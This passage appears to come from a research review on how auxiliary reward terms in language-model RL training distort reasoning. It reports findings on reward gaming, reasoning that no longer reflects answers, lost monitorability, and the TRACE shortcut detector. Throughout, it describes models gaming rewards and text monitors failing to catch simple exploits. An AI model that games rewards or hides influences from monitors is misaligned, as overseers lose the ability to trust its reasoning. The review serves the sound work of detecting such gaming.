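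A reward for matching reasoning removed nearly all the mismatches. The model lost 0.5 points for a mismatch, compared with the 4 it gained for a successful exploit. But the same judge gave this reward and measured the mismatches, so the measurement was no longer independent. Models whose reasoning matched also behaved in misaligned ways about three times as often on separate tests, so the gaming was still harmful when it was visible.

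UK AISI doubts that the finding carries over directly to production training. Leading developers may not use a KL penalty, may remove flawed problems, or may train models to reason honestly. The flawed problems in the experiment were also unusually easy to exploit. Public sources disagree about which developers use a KL penalty. UK AISI counts Kimi among those that use one or something equivalent, while Lambert lists recent Kimi models as trained without one.

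*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that training can put pressure on written reasoning even when no reward depends directly on that reasoning. UK AISI argues that companies that claim not to optimise their models' reasoning should also report indirect pressures such as a KL penalty.

### Entropy in planning and in wording

An average over all tokens can also misrepresent the effect of an entropy bonus. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) separate planning tokens from the rest. They take phrases of three to five words from successful solutions, group those with similar meanings, and keep the groups that occur in the most solutions. "Let's try a different approach" is a typical planning phrase.

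Fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens belonged to such phrases. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) similarly finds that the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy are mostly common mathematical terms and formatting symbols.

When Wang, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with an entropy bonus, token entropy rose as intended, but responses grew uncontrollably long and validation accuracy stagnated. The model scored 57.4% on MATH500, compared with 77.6% for plain GRPO, although it did slightly better on AMC 2023. A developer watching only the entropy curve would have thought the bonus was working.

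A drop in the same curve can also be a false alarm. In a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, token entropy collapsed while the variety of planning phrases stayed high. Most tokens carry out routine steps, so average entropy falls as the model predicts those steps more confidently. But varied planning phrases don't guarantee varied plans, because a model can write that it will try a different approach and then repeat the old one.

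In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a more direct test. They took 441 maths problems on which two 7-billion-parameter models each produced at least eight correct solutions in 32 attempts. For each problem, they compared exactly eight correct solutions from each model, because a more accurate model would otherwise have more chances to show a second strategy. They removed the final answers and used an embedding model to group the solutions by strategy. To set the cutoff for grouping, annotators had labelled pairs of solutions without knowing which method produced them.

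Plain GRPO produced 2.31 strategies per problem, and the paper's own method, which rewards entropy only in correct responses, produced 2.68. That restriction removes the reward for varied mistakes but not for varied wording. The paper did not count strategies for an ordinary entropy bonus. The ordinary bonus kept token entropy above plain GRPO's but did not raise the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, a failure that would not be visible from entropy alone. That chance was slightly lower with the bonus than with plain GRPO, at 69.5% against 70.1% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 76.9% against 77.2% for a larger one.

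### Shorter reasoning that explains less

When a model's token count falls, the model may be padding less or giving a poorer account of how it reaches its answers. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B with a hard length limit, a target length in the prompt, or a reward for responses shorter than the rest of their group. With three targets, this gave 15 settings.

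Their measure of faithfulness asks whether the reasoning helps another model predict the first model's answer to a related question. If the predictor's accuracy is a₀ without the reasoning and a₁ with it, the gain is

$$
G=\frac{a_1-a_0}{1-a_0}
$$

A predictor that improves from 70% to 79% accuracy has a gain of 30%, because it closes 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. For Olmo3-7B, the target-length method shortened the reasoning by about 70% and reduced the gain from 38.4% to around 21%.

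Most of this loss came from models answering less consistently, not from missing explanations. One version of Olmo3-7B still described a patient's glucose level as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers no longer depended reliably on glucose. A reader would find nothing wrong with any single response and would notice the change only by asking related questions or sampling the same question several times.

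In other settings, training did make reasoning more concise. The group-relative reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain from 29.8% to 33.1%. A developer who treated every large drop in length as suspicious would have rejected this run.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured monitorability, meaning whether a monitor can detect from the reasoning alone that something improper influenced the answer. The score runs from 0 to 1. When the influence was a user's opinion, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. When the influence was a misleading remark in a medical question, the shortest target lowered the score by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. Some responses no longer mentioned the remark, while others presented it as confirming a clinical argument.

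The loss depended more on how far training had shortened the reasoning than on its final length. A developer therefore can't set one safe minimum length, such as 500 tokens, for every model.

### How early a model can earn the reward

Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to detect a shortcut if the reasoning looks plausible but didn't produce the answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) proposes TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation), which measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward.

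The trainer cuts off a response's reasoning at several points, forces the model to answer at each one, and records the average reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of reasoning kept. Suppose a model solving a problem honestly earns 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 when it keeps 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning, for a score of 0.33. A model using a shortcut might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points, for a score of 0.95. Wang, Joshi and colleagues flag a response if its score is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

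TRACE was tested on models trained with deliberate flaws in either the prompts or the checker, and compared with language models that monitored the reasoning text. In one test with a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 on maths, against about 0.7 for the monitor. On code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

Response length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not a model was gaming the reward, so routine monitoring of either would not have revealed the gaming. This experiment concerns the task reward, so applying TRACE to auxiliary terms is an extrapolation, though the method should suit some of them. For example, if a model writes a stock sentence between its reasoning tags, cutting that sentence should barely affect its performance.

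TRACE could also help test a length penalty, because a model that has stopped padding should need most of the reasoning it still writes. But a high score could come from either padding or a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues warn that needlessly long reasoning inflates the score, and suggest measuring this inflation on clean problems. The method is also less suitable for multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the answers, and its threshold is too high if the original model already used the shortcut. It can't score a response with no reasoning.

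### Does capability bring subtlety?

The same experiments provide the most direct evidence that cheap satisfaction becomes harder to see. Text monitors with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters all became less accurate as the models they were checking got stronger. Larger monitors did better, but going from 14 to 72 billion parameters helped little.

In at least one maths test, the monitor mostly relied on logical errors as a sign of gaming. A stronger model makes fewer such errors, so its reasoning looks better even if it uses exactly the same shortcut. The monitor's higher miss rate therefore doesn't show that the shortcut has become cleverer, but a developer who depends on the monitor will still catch less of the gaming.

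A complicated shortcut can be easier to see than a simple one. When exploiting a flaw took several steps of calculation, the models had to write those steps down, and the largest monitor caught the exploit, but it missed exploits of the simplest flaws. Most known shortcuts for auxiliary terms are simple, so even weak models can use them without leaving much trace in the text.

The published cases can't show whether these failures become harder to see, because they over-represent visible ones. Suppose training produces 40 visible cases and 60 subtle ones, and researchers report 90% of the visible cases but only 10% of the subtle ones. The literature would then contain 36 visible cases and 6 subtle ones, so only 14% of published cases would be subtle when the true share is 60%.

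Fixing loopholes also makes a larger share of the remaining ones subtle, even if models never get stronger. In SocioHack, for example, each new rule left the policy with only the less obvious loopholes.

UK AISI's study doesn't vary capability. Its two models are about the same size but were trained differently, so Qwen's higher mismatch rate isn't evidence about the effect of scale. In Lewis-Lim et al., the group-relative length reward lowered faithfulness from 32.7% to 23.0% in Qwen3-4B but raised it in Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with stronger models being able to supply the intended property more easily, but the two models also differ in design, and training shortened the smaller model's reasoning more.

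Gaming is probably harder to recognise from written reasoning alone when models are more capable. For auxiliary terms, nobody has shown that developers who also use other checks miss a larger share of gaming as capability increases.

### Checks for long training runs

Developers can log each metric by region with little extra effort. They can record separate KL values for the reasoning and the output, along with the total for the whole response. To measure length, they can count every token the model generates, whatever label the response carries. For entropy, they need at least to separate planning phrases from other tokens. Entropy is also worth logging when the only auxiliary term is a length penalty. After such training, *DLER* (2025) found fewer high-entropy tokens in one 7-billion-parameter model and slightly more in another.

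Held-out measures of the property take more resources to run, so developers may use them only at selected checkpoints. Examples include the number of different strategies in equal-sized sets of correct solutions, consistency across repeated samples, and how much reading the reasoning improves predictions. A developer should choose the measure before training starts, because it is easy to find some measure that improved once training is over.

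Comparing training runs with and without the term shows whether the term caused a change. If a full second run would take too much compute, the developer can branch from a checkpoint, set the term's weight to zero in one branch, and train both for the same number of steps. If the logged metric differs between the branches but the held-out measure doesn't, the term is probably changing only the logged metric. Repeating the comparison with several seeds helps rule out chance. A model branched late in training may retain behavior it learned under the term, so it also helps to train a small run without the term from the beginning.

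Reading samples at fixed intervals can catch problems that nobody thought to measure. At step 100 of Gan and colleagues' run without a length limit, only 3.9% of non-thinking responses contained words typical of reasoning, but someone who read 50 at random would have had an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If a behaviour appeared in one response in 1,000, the chance would be 5%. The sample should be random, because the highest-scoring responses don't show how common a behaviour is, and it should include the raw text with all its markers.

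These checks are no longer independent if developers add them to the reward. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model trained to lower its TRACE score would learn to exploit flaws only after its full reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), Anwar, Bakker and colleagues nevertheless trained directly for better reasoning by maximising the mutual information between the reasoning and the output. This recovered most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with degraded reasoning.

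A model could in principle raise that mutual information just by copying its answer into its reasoning, much as it could copy a random seed under Info-GRPO. But Anwar and colleagues also report that monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour, and copying an answer would not obviously cause that improvement.
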